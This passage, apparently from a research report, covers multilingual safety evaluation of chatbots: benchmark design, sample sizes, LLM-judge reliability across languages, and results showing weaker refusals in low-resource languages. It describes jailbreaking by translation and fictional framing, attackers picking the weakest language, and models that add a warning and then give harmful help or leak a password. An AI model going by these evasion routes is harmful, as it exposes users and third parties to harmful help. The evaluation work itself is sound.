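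Every language has the same prompts, so differences in results are hard to attribute to the choice of topics. But the Javanese prompts cover only harms that someone first thought of in English. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which uses harms specific to each country, criticizes translated benchmarks in general for this limitation.

Test prompts can be translated from languages other than English. For *All Languages Matter* (2023), Wang, Tu and colleagues built XSafety mostly from a Chinese dataset, partly because developers were less likely to have trained their models on it than on the well-known OpenAI and Anthropic datasets. XSafety has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, with 200 for each of 14 safety issues. The team removed prompts tied to China, such as one about migrants and crime in Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. This made the set suitable for more countries, but the team did not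 replace the prompts it removed with ones about harms local to the other nine languages. Google Translate produced the first drafts, and professional translators proofread them twice, changing 15.5% in the first round and 3.4% in the second. They also adjusted sentences that would not express the same harm in the other culture.

Adapting a prompt to a new language and culture is sometimes called transcreation. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines it with direct translation and native text in a benchmark of 45,000 items in 12 languages. In its procedure, software translates an English prompt, a language model checks whether the harmful intent and local details are right, and another step revises poor translations before people review them. In the samples the team checked, plain translation by a language model had errors in 71% of the Bengali items and 36% of the Malay ones,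 and the full procedure reduced this to 12% and 3%. The remaining errors were four times as common in Bengali as in Malay, which could itself create a difference in test results between the two languages.

LinguaSafe took its native text from online forums, social media and native speakers, and used two guard classifiers to pick out the harmful items. This saves work, but it may exclude harms that the classifiers miss in those languages, and those harms are some of the most useful to test.

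Native speakers can also write the prompts. Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, paid people to write about 900 harmful prompts in each of eight languages for the Aya Red-teaming dataset. The writers labeled each harm as "global" if people anywhere would recognize it, or "local" if recognizing it depends on knowledge of a culture or its history. One local prompt in Filipino asks why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't be educated. A benchmark translated from English probably wouldn't include it. Overall, 34% of the prompts were local, and the share ranged from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

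When writers create separate prompts for each language, the languages no longer have the same test. If a model does worse in Filipino than in Arabic, the Filipino writers may have written harder prompts. Aakanksha and colleagues recognized this and made a second set by translating the English prompts into the other languages. Before the experiments, they also converted the Hindi prompts, which the writers had typed in Latin letters, into Hindi script. This made the text more standard but less like what the writers had typed.

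For most tests, the best solution seems to be using both a translated set of prompts to compare languages and a native set to find local harms. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) describe their own translated benchmark of 280 prompts in English and five Indian languages as a necessary first step but not a sufficient one. Many developers stop at translation, according to *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, a review of 37 benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026.

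### How many prompts are enough

Very small tests can produce absurd results. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, mention a test of a clinical model in which only one patient had the outcome. The reported c-statistic was a perfect 1.00, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.00. To find a sensible minimum, they drew 10,000 samples at each of 12 sizes from the records of more than two million British patients, and compared how six models performed on the samples and on the full dataset. They recommend at least 100 patients with the outcome, and ideally 200 or more.

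Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, describe the usual rule of thumb for sample size, which is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. They treat this only as a starting point, because precision also depends on how spread out the predicted risks are. They prefer to calculate the sample size from the model's expected performance, how common the outcome is, and how narrow the confidence intervals should be.

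How hard the rule is to meet depends on the outcome. To test a guard classifier, researchers can collect 200 harmful and 200 benign texts in each language. To test a forecast of unsafe answers, they need enough prompts for the chatbot to fail that many times. If it fails on 2% of prompts, they need 5,000 prompts per language to expect 100 failures and 10,000 to expect 200. At that rate, MultiJail's 315 prompts would produce about six failures. M-ALERT, the benchmark introduced in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, is large enough, with 15,000 prompts per language, but it covers only English, French, German, Italian and Spanish.

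The clinical rule was designed for measures such as the c-statistic and calibration slope. Researchers who only want to know the failure rate can instead base the number of prompts on the margin of error they want. If the true rate is 2%, about 750 independent prompts give a margin of one percentage point either way, and 5,000 give 0.4 points. Comparing languages takes more prompts. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 2% and 3%, researchers need about 3,800 prompts in each language if the two sets are unrelated.

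A test may also find no failures at all, which doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the formula that medical researchers use when none of n patients has a side effect. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If no failures occur among 300 patients or prompts, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n, where n is the number of patients or prompts. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent prompts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 harmless answers are compatible with a failure rate of nearly 1%, and a chatbot that received 10,000 similar prompts a day could still give almost 100 unsafe answers daily. To lower the bound to 0.1%, researchers need about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

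*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a safety test that finds no unsafe answers, since the judge may have missed some.

### Repeated runs and variants of one prompt

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Five runs of one prompt are not, because a chatbot that refuses it once will probably refuse it again. Paraphrases and prompts made from one template have the same problem to a lesser degree. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends a standard correction from survey research, the design effect:

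design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of responses in a group, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent responses that would carry the same information. The table applies this to three tests that each produce 300 responses and no failures:

| Test | Correlation (ρ) | Effective sample size | 95% upper bound |
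|---|---|---|---|
| 300 unrelated prompts, one run each | – | 300 | 1.0% |
| 60 prompts, five runs each | 0.5 | 100 | 3.0% |
| 60 prompts, five runs each | 1 | 60 | 4.9% |

A team that sees no failures can't estimate the correlation between them from its own results, so it should assume a high one.

The correction can be large. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It collected 8,830 responses from only 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.171, so the full set carried about as much information as 1,716 independent responses, and the published confidence intervals were roughly 2.3 times too narrow. The main effects remained when the researchers accounted for the grouping.

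Results also depend on whether a report counts prompts or responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a test of Claude 2, an older Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a flagged answer. The 95% confidence interval for the share of prompts that lead to one is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many were harmful, so the result doesn't show how often a user who sent one of these prompts would get a harmful answer.

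Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how consistently a model handles a prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B with different random seeds and settings. A single run matched the majority result of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three runs matched it 95% of the time. However, 300 different prompts run once give a better estimate of the failure rate across many kinds of request than 60 prompts run five times. The larger set also costs more to write, especially if native speakers have to write it.

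Translations of the same prompt also form a group. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the example of a mathematics benchmark with each question in many languages, and recommends standard errors that account for the grouping. MultiJail has 3,150 items but only 315 different requests, each in ten languages, so an average over all the items is less certain than it would be with 3,150 independent requests. Shared prompts help when comparing two languages, however, because researchers can compare the answers to each request directly, which largely cancels out differences in topic difficulty.

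### Which languages to cover

The choice of languages can determine whether a model looks safe. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reexamined XSafety's results for Vicuna, an older open model. Vicuna's average harmlessness score was 69.3 out of 100 over ten languages, but only 18.4 in Bengali. Without Bengali, Hindi and Arabic, the average would have been 84.9.

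No one can test every language thoroughly. Testing 20 languages with 5,000 prompts each takes 100,000 prompts, and people speak more than 7,000 languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a July brief from an industry group of leading AI developers, suggests dividing languages into three tiers. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The first tier would get full coverage, and developers would choose its languages by number of speakers, the presence of dangerous groups, available resources, and diversity of scripts and language families. The second tier would get basic coverage. The third would be for low-resource languages, and developers would set a minimum level of safety for these and direct some research toward them.

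Tiers make sense for ordinary use, because a weakness in a widely spoken language affects more people. They work less well against attackers, who can pick whichever language has the weakest safeguards. In Deng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to an average of 6% of prompts in the nine languages other than English. An attacker who could try every language would have gotten an unsafe answer to 27% of prompts in at least one of them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends covering more languages in tests of deliberate attacks, including languages that few people use with the product. It does not assign languages to tiers or set a number of prompts for any of them.

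Current coverage is far narrower, with most multilingual safety benchmarks including 10 to 20 languages, according to the Forum. Krasnodębska and colleagues counted 111 languages across the datasets they reviewed, but 90% of the datasets included at least one non-English language from the best-resourced class, while only 8% included one from the class with almost no digital text.

Research papers show a similar imbalance. Yong and colleagues searched the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops for safety papers. Among those from 2024, they found 118 that studied only English and 35 (23% of the total) that covered any other language. The difference had grown from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, and they describe the gap as growing, but the share covering other languages was no smaller than in 2020, when it was one paper in seven. Chinese, the second most studied language,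 appeared about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

Developers' own reports had similar gaps. Yong and colleagues looked at 24 leading models with published reports and found that 20 supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming.

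## Checking that safe responses are judged consistently across languages

After collecting a chatbot's answers in several languages, researchers have to decide which are safe. Many use an LLM judge, and some ask native speakers to check its labels. If the judge misses more unsafe answers in Telugu than in French, the chatbot will look safer in Telugu even if it behaves the same way in both.

Medical studies can also judge the same outcome inconsistently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a review of 27 studies of models that predict delirium, a state of sudden confusion. Some studies relied on structured assessments and others on nurses' observations or old medical charts, and they differed in how often they checked for delirium. As a result, the recorded rate of delirium varied widely. A model could seem to underestimate the risk at one hospital only because the staff there checked more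 thoroughly.

### How to measure agreement

Two people who label answers at random will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two raters each call half of 100 answers unsafe, and they agree on 80. By chance they would agree on about 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6. When seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia on 100 chest X-rays, kappa between pairs of them ranged from 0.38 to 0.80, with a median of 0.59.

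Kappa can be misleading when almost all answers are safe. If two raters each call 2 of 100 answers unsafe but choose different ones, they agree on 96% of the answers, yet kappa is about zero. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found this pattern when they gave six judges the same answers in English and five other languages. On questions about automated decisions and regulated advice, such as finance, the judge Command-A's verdicts on whether an answer was safe had 98.7% agreement across languages, but a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.09. Alpha is similar to kappa but allows more than two sets of labels. Researchers should report raw agreement alongside kappa or alpha, because high raw agreement may only mean that the judge calls nearly everything safe.

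### The joint test by government institutes

In January 2026, AI safety institutes and government offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK published a joint test of chatbots and of the methods used to judge their answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The participants translated over 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (using a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). A third model judged the answers, and human annotators then checked its labels.

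The annotators found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't specify which model got which score. Other languages generally did slightly worse than English, but all stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, with acceptability of about 50% in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, the acceptability rate for English was about 8% below the best other language for one model and 14% below for the other.

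The LLM judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of labels in six of the ten languages: Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%), Mandarin (10.6%), Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). These figures seem to include disagreements about whether an answer was a refusal. In French, for example, the judge and the humans agreed on acceptability 97% of the time.

The Japanese team published enough detail to show which way the judge was wrong. These are its results for 400 answers from each model:

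| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable answers, according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Unacceptable answers that the judge caught | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable answers that the judge called unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Refusals, according to humans | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals that the judge missed | 85 | 74 |

The judge never labeled an acceptable answer unacceptable, but it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly two-thirds of the second's. The judge's labels alone would have given rates of unacceptable answers of 10% and 3%, compared with 20% and 7.5% from the human labels. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's labels, which may have made them more likely to agree with it, so the judge may have missed even more.

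Disagreements were most often about answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. In one example, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether they could use it for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this because it was factual and included a warning, but the human annotator thought it encouraged the test. In a French example, a model said it couldn't reveal a password but could remind the user that it wasn't "Delta012", which was the actual password. The judge concluded that the model had kept the secret.

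Scoring the warning and the help separately can catch this error. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) uses one score for whether an answer legitimizes the harmful goal and another for whether it enables that goal, so a disapproving comment doesn't offset the score for giving useful instructions.

The joint test's main results came from a single run per language, although the team had checked consistency in a few languages beforehand. Most languages had few annotators, and Telugu and Farsi had only one each. The models also often answered in the wrong language. One gave over 75% of its answers to Telugu prompts in English, so the 15% disagreement isn't a reliable measure of how well the judge handles Telugu. The Japanese team dates the exercise to before February 2025, so the acceptability rates are weak evidence about current models.

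### Why non-engagement needs its own label

Irrelevant or incoherent answers are usually labeled safe if a test's only labels are safe and unsafe. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) explicitly prompts its judge to consider an answer safe if it is incoherent, repetitive or nonsensical.

Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, avoided this by using three labels in their test of seven African languages. An answer is "jailbroken" if it does what the harmful prompt asked, "refused" if it explicitly declines, and "deflected" if it does neither. Here are the results for an older OpenAI model and a newer one from Google:

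| Model | Prompts | Jailbroken | Refused | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | English | 39.9% | 56.3% | 3.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | African languages | 38.1% | 17.8% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | English | 2.1% | 76.0% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | African languages | 2.4% | 53.6% | 44.0% |

GPT-3.5 refused less than a third as often in the African languages as in English, but with only two labels it would look slightly safer in the African languages, because deflected answers would count as safe. The "deflected" label still needs careful interpretation, since Gemini 3.1 Pro presumably understood the English prompts, and many of its deflected answers in English may have been safe changes of subject rather than confusion.

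Researchers also have to decide whether to include non-engagement in the total. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports labels for Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the MultiJail prompts. The judge, GPT-4o, marked no English answers as invalid, but it marked 94 of 311 Swahili answers as invalid and 129 as unsafe. The unsafe rate in Swahili is therefore 41% of all answers, or 59% of the valid ones. The 41% rate describes what users would have received from that model, while the 59% rate better indicates what might happen if a later version understood Swahili better but was no safer. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked only 71 of the Swahili answers as invalid, so the gap between the two rates also depends on the judge.

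Non-engagement is hard to label even with clear definitions. *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tested models on spoken prompts, compared a judge's labels with those of two people. The judge disagreed with them in 54 of 360 comparisons, and 52 of these disagreements involved deflection. Only two were between a refusal and a jailbroken answer.

### Indirect refusals

In the joint test, models often avoided a blunt "no" in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, perhaps because it would be impolite. Some answers explained the law and suggested a legal alternative without an explicit refusal. In Farsi, the judge detected refusals only when they came at the start of the answer. In Kiswahili, it labeled more answers as refusals than the humans did, but it still missed one that began "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't").

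A difference in refusal rates between Farsi and English may therefore come partly from where the refusal appears in the answer. It helps to ask separately whether the answer declined the request and whether it gave harmful help. An answer that politely changes the subject would get a "no" on both questions.

A judge that is reliable at identifying refusal may be less reliable at identifying unsafe compliance. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested prompts that combined English with Chinese or Spanish and had people check 185 responses. Both judges agreed with the people more often about refusal than about unsafe compliance.

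### Checking the judge in each language

Some judges agree well with human annotators outside English. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), kappa between the judge and human annotators on whether answers were safe was 0.84 in both Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 in Marathi. But these results apply only to the judge, instructions and answers tested. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a single kappa of about 0.64 for 12 South Asian languages together, so the value for any one language could be much lower.

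A guard classifier's accuracy can vary a lot between languages. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared Qwen Guard's labels with human labels on 50 prompts per language. They agreed on 100% of the prompts in Korean, 86% in Bengali and Telugu, and 70% in Swahili. With only 50 prompts, the true figure for Swahili could be anywhere from about 56% to 81%. GPT-5 translated the answers in other languages into Korean for the annotators, so some of the apparent errors in those languages may come from the translation.

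Translation can change the labels in other ways. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that more Igbo and Swahili answers were labeled harmful after they were translated into English. This doesn't show which labels were right, since a translation can either reveal harm that a judge missed or add harm that wasn't there. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) judged the original text because early experiments suggested this was more accurate than judging translations. Researchers should compare both approaches with the judgments of native speakers who read the original answers.

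They should also compare the labels answer by answer, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation*, people labeled 136 of 300 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150, which the paper describes as closely consistent. People and GPT-4o could have disagreed about dozens of answers and still produced these totals.

Many teams never check their LLM judges in the languages where errors are most likely. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviewed 33 multilingual papers that used LLM judges for various tasks. Of these, 23 compared the judge with human or other trusted labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. One team built a judge for five languages and compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that judged text in low-resource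 languages.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If researchers know how often a judge is wrong, they can correct its results. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here the judge is the test and an unsafe answer is the disease, so sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that the judge catches and specificity is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. The judge's unsafe labels are a mix of correct ones and false alarms:

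observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does, gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge labels 10% of answers unsafe in each of two languages, P and Q. Its specificity is 0.98 in both, but its sensitivity is 0.95 in P and only 0.70 in Q. The true rates are

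P: (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.93 ≈ 8.6%

Q: (0.10 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.68 ≈ 11.8%

The chatbot gives unsafe answers over a third more often in Q, although the judge's results look the same. False alarms also matter, because a judge with a specificity of 0.90 would label 10% of answers unsafe even if every answer were safe.

The corrected rates are less certain than they look, because researchers have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. A simplified version of their formula, for 3,000 judged answers in each language, gives these margins:

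| Answers checked by humans, per language | Language P | Language Q |
|---|---|---|
| 100 safe, 100 unsafe | 8.6% ± 3.0 | 11.8% ± 4.2 |
| 400 safe, 100 unsafe | 8.6% ± 1.8 | 11.8% ± 2.8 |

With 200 human labels per language, the researchers couldn't rule out that the two rates are equal. Checking more safe answers helps most because they are so common that a small error in specificity changes the result a lot. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small pilot, of perhaps ten answers of each type, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Researchers also need to check answers that the judge labeled safe, since any unsafe answers it missed are among them.

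The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator, Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), is then small. If J is 0.2, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of five points in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends reporting J and treating all estimates with more caution when it is low.

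A correction based on a judge's errors in one setting can be wrong in another. Fiedler shows this by comparing two models' accuracy on a multiple-choice test. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, so a shared correction could make the more accurate model look clearly worse in that subject. Fiedler compared models, but the same arithmetic applies to languages. If researchers measured sensitivity in P and applied it to Q, they would get 8.6% for both and miss the difference.

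### Combining many judge labels with a few human ones

Researchers can also correct a judge's average directly, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* does, by adding the average difference between human and judge ratings on a human-labeled sample. If the judge rates 10% of all responses unsafe, and the human unsafe rate in the sample is 3 percentage points higher than the judge's, the corrected estimate is 13%.

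This works if the sample resembles the full set of answers, but human labels often don't come from such a sample. Raters may skip disturbing content, and the people willing to do the work may be younger or better educated than the chatbot's users. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a method for this situation. It has three steps:

1. Train a model to predict how people would rate an answer, using the answer, the rater's characteristics and an LLM judge's rating. The judge's instructions ask it to rate as a person with those characteristics would.
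2. Average the predictions over the answers and raters of interest.
3. Measure the prediction errors on the human-labeled answers, give more weight to underrepresented answers and raters, and add the weighted average error to the result.

Suppose the predicted unsafe rate is 10%. Half of the chatbot's answers in actual use concern politics, but only 20% of the human-labeled answers do, because many raters skipped political ones. The unsafe rate from human labels is 7 percentage points higher than predicted on political answers and 1 point higher on the rest. Without weighting, the average error is 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.2 points, so the corrected estimate is 12.2%. Weighting the labeled answers to match actual use gives an average error of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4 points and an estimate of 14%.

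Statisticians call the method "doubly robust" because the estimate is valid if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. If the predictions are right on average for every kind of answer and rater, their errors average out to zero, even after weighting. The weighted errors also cancel any bias in the predictions, provided the weights are right.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on simulated and partly simulated data, where they knew the right answer. It gave less biased estimates and more reliable confidence intervals than methods that assume a representative sample. They didn't test whether it could correct safety ratings across languages. The method also assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same answer the same way wherever they are. If Swahili speakers in Kenya and Tanzania disagree about what is harmful, and the data don't record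 their country, the method can't correct for this. A team with no Swahili-speaking raters would have to assume that other people's ratings apply to Swahili speakers.

### When human raters disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people also disagree with each other. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, agreement among native speakers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 in English but 0.70 in Bengali. A judge that disagrees with one Bengali speaker may still agree with another. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have settled their disagreements by a fixed rule.

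Some disagreements come from mistakes or vague instructions. In the joint test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes a reviewer changed their mind on a second look. Clearer rules and more reviewers can reduce this kind of disagreement.

Adding more raters won't help when people apply different laws or norms. The joint test's Cantonese prompts were in the Hong Kong dialect, but the annotation followed the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. Providing the poem was harmless under Canadian law, so the prompt no longer tested for copyright violations.

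Averaging can hide such differences. If 60% of raters in one country and 20% in another call an answer unsafe, the average of 40% describes neither country. Researchers can instead estimate a rate for each group, and Guerdan and colleagues' method can also estimate how much raters within a group disagree. Developers still have to decide which group's norms to follow, but this is easier if researchers report who the raters were, where they lived and what rules they followed.

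## What tests show about refusals and harmful answers across languages and countries

Early tests found large gaps between languages. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues tested GPT-4 with harmful English prompts translated into other languages. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, translations into low-resource languages got past its safeguards up to 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues' MultiJail results from the same year showed a gap in the same direction. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about the models people use today.

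### Recent models in African languages

The newest study is *AfriGuard*, in which Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in English, Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. They used xAI's Grok 3 to write scenarios set in particular African countries, each with two harmful and two benign requests. In one scenario, fraudsters pose as a UN agency to collect donations for refugees in Goma. The harmful request asks for a phishing email, and the benign one asks how to register a charity there. Native speakers checked the scenarios and labels and corrected machine translations of the prompts. The English and African-language prompts describe the same local situations, so differences in the results should come mostly from the language.

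An LLM judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how each response handled risk and how well it was written. A response handled risk well if it declined or redirected a harmful request, or helped with a benign one. These are the scores out of 100 for six of the models:

| Model | Risk handling, English | Risk handling, African languages | Writing quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 86.2 |
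| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 46.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.2 | 46.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 78.0 | 36.0 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 8.4 |

On direct requests like these, GPT-5.6 Luna was almost as safe in the African languages as in English. The gap was 44 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Many responses from the weaker models were harmless only because they were incoherent or incomplete, and under its instructions the judge gave such responses no credit. Llama's score of 32.2 therefore doesn't mean it gave harmful answers to the other 68% of prompts.

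Human reviewers checked samples of the judge's labels in three of the ten languages. They agreed with 92% to 95% of the labels in Amharic, 94% to 96% in Swahili and 87% to 90% in Yoruba. The reviewers were asked whether they agreed with the judge's label, which may have raised these figures. The judge is from the same model family as the top scorer, so it may have favored that model's style.

Azime and colleagues chose this judge partly because other models often did not return judgments. Gemini 3.8 Flash blocked or failed to return 5% of judgments on harmful prompts in English, but 36% in the African languages. For Claude Fable 5, the figures were 63% and 71%. Dropping the missing judgments would remove a larger share of the harmful prompts in African languages than in English, which could bias the comparison.

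### Lower refusal rates in low-resource languages

Other studies report much larger gaps, but their methods are weaker. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 with 14 harmful prompts in each of four West African languages. The model refused about 90% of the prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

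The English prompts were blunt requests, such as how to kill someone without getting caught. The prompts in the other languages had the same intent but framed it as folklore, historical research or a scene with a traditional ruler. Faruna did this to imitate how local people might write, and argues that a safe model should recognize the intent either way. But fictional framing is also a common way to get around safeguards in English, so the test can't separate the effect of language from that of framing.

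Another problem is how Faruna counted refusals. The program looked for English phrases such as "I can't" and "unable to provide", and counted most responses under 20 words as refusals, so it would have missed a long refusal written in Yoruba. The samples are also very small. If the model refused 5 of 14 prompts in Igala, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 61%, which includes the rate reported for Yoruba. *LSR* therefore gives a reason to test these languages properly, but it doesn't establish how they rank or how large the gap is.

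In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an older open model, on the same harmful prompts in every language. She took the prompts from established English datasets and translated them with Google's translation service into Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik. She also included Yoruba for comparison.

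| Language | Native speakers | Harmful prompts the model complied with |
|---|---|---|
| English | 380 million | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 5.1 million | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 47 million | 61.5% |
| Bashkir | 1.1 million | 87.9% |
| Tajik | 8.4 million | 92.0% |

A language's number of speakers is a poor guide to these results. Belarusian has far fewer speakers than Yoruba, but it has more digital text and tools and is closely related to Russian.

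The exact figures depend on WildGuard, the guard classifier that judged the responses. Ivanova reports no check of WildGuard against human labels in any of these languages. Azime and colleagues found that WildGuard tends to miss harmful prompts in African languages. Recognizing a refusal is a different task, but that result is a good reason to check how well WildGuard does it. If WildGuard recognized only one in four Bashkir refusals, a model that refused half of the prompts would appear to comply with 87.5% of them, almost exactly the published rate.

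Ivanova also counts every response that isn't a refusal as compliance, so an incoherent reply in Bashkir would count. In Belarusian, the model complied with about 24% of prompts by this definition, but the attack success rate was 16%. The translations are also in doubt, since Ivanova checked them using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi, and says she is least confident about Bashkir. The results are strong evidence that this model behaves differently in Bashkir and Tajik than in English, but weak evidence that it gives harmful help nine times out of ten.

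Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, avoided LLM judges, which they considered unreliable in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They tested open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families, including a Qwen model adapted to African languages. Native speakers corrected machine translations of Do-Not-Answer, a set of English requests that models should decline, then rewrote the prompts to fit local culture.

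The team calculated the probability that a model would produce one of a list of standard refusal phrases, in English or the local language, rather than counting refusals. The average probability was 1.05% for the plain translations and 1.15% for the localized prompts. The team interprets this as a failure to begin a refusal in over 98.8% of cases. That overstates the result, because a model can refuse in many ways that aren't on the list. The published comparison also has no matching figure for English, where the probability of these exact phrases might be low too.

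The native speakers who read the models' responses found that one model copied Twi prompts back or inserted Bible verses, and another switched from Twi to French or Wolof. In one Swahili example, however, Mistral clearly understood the request and gave a fluent, harmful answer, so poor command of Swahili can't explain why it didn't refuse.

Even the order of the languages can change with the prompts. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tested three older open models on MultiJail and on a multilingual version of AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. GPT-4o judged the responses. These are the attack success rates for two of the models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, before any additional safety training:

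| Model and prompts | English | Chinese | Korean | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, AdvBench | 1.0% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MultiJail | 2.5% | 9.5% | 14.6% | 20.3% | 14.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 1.5% | 12.5% | 19.2% | 40.1% | 48.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 14.6% | 20.3% | 52.4% | 49.5% | 37.8% |

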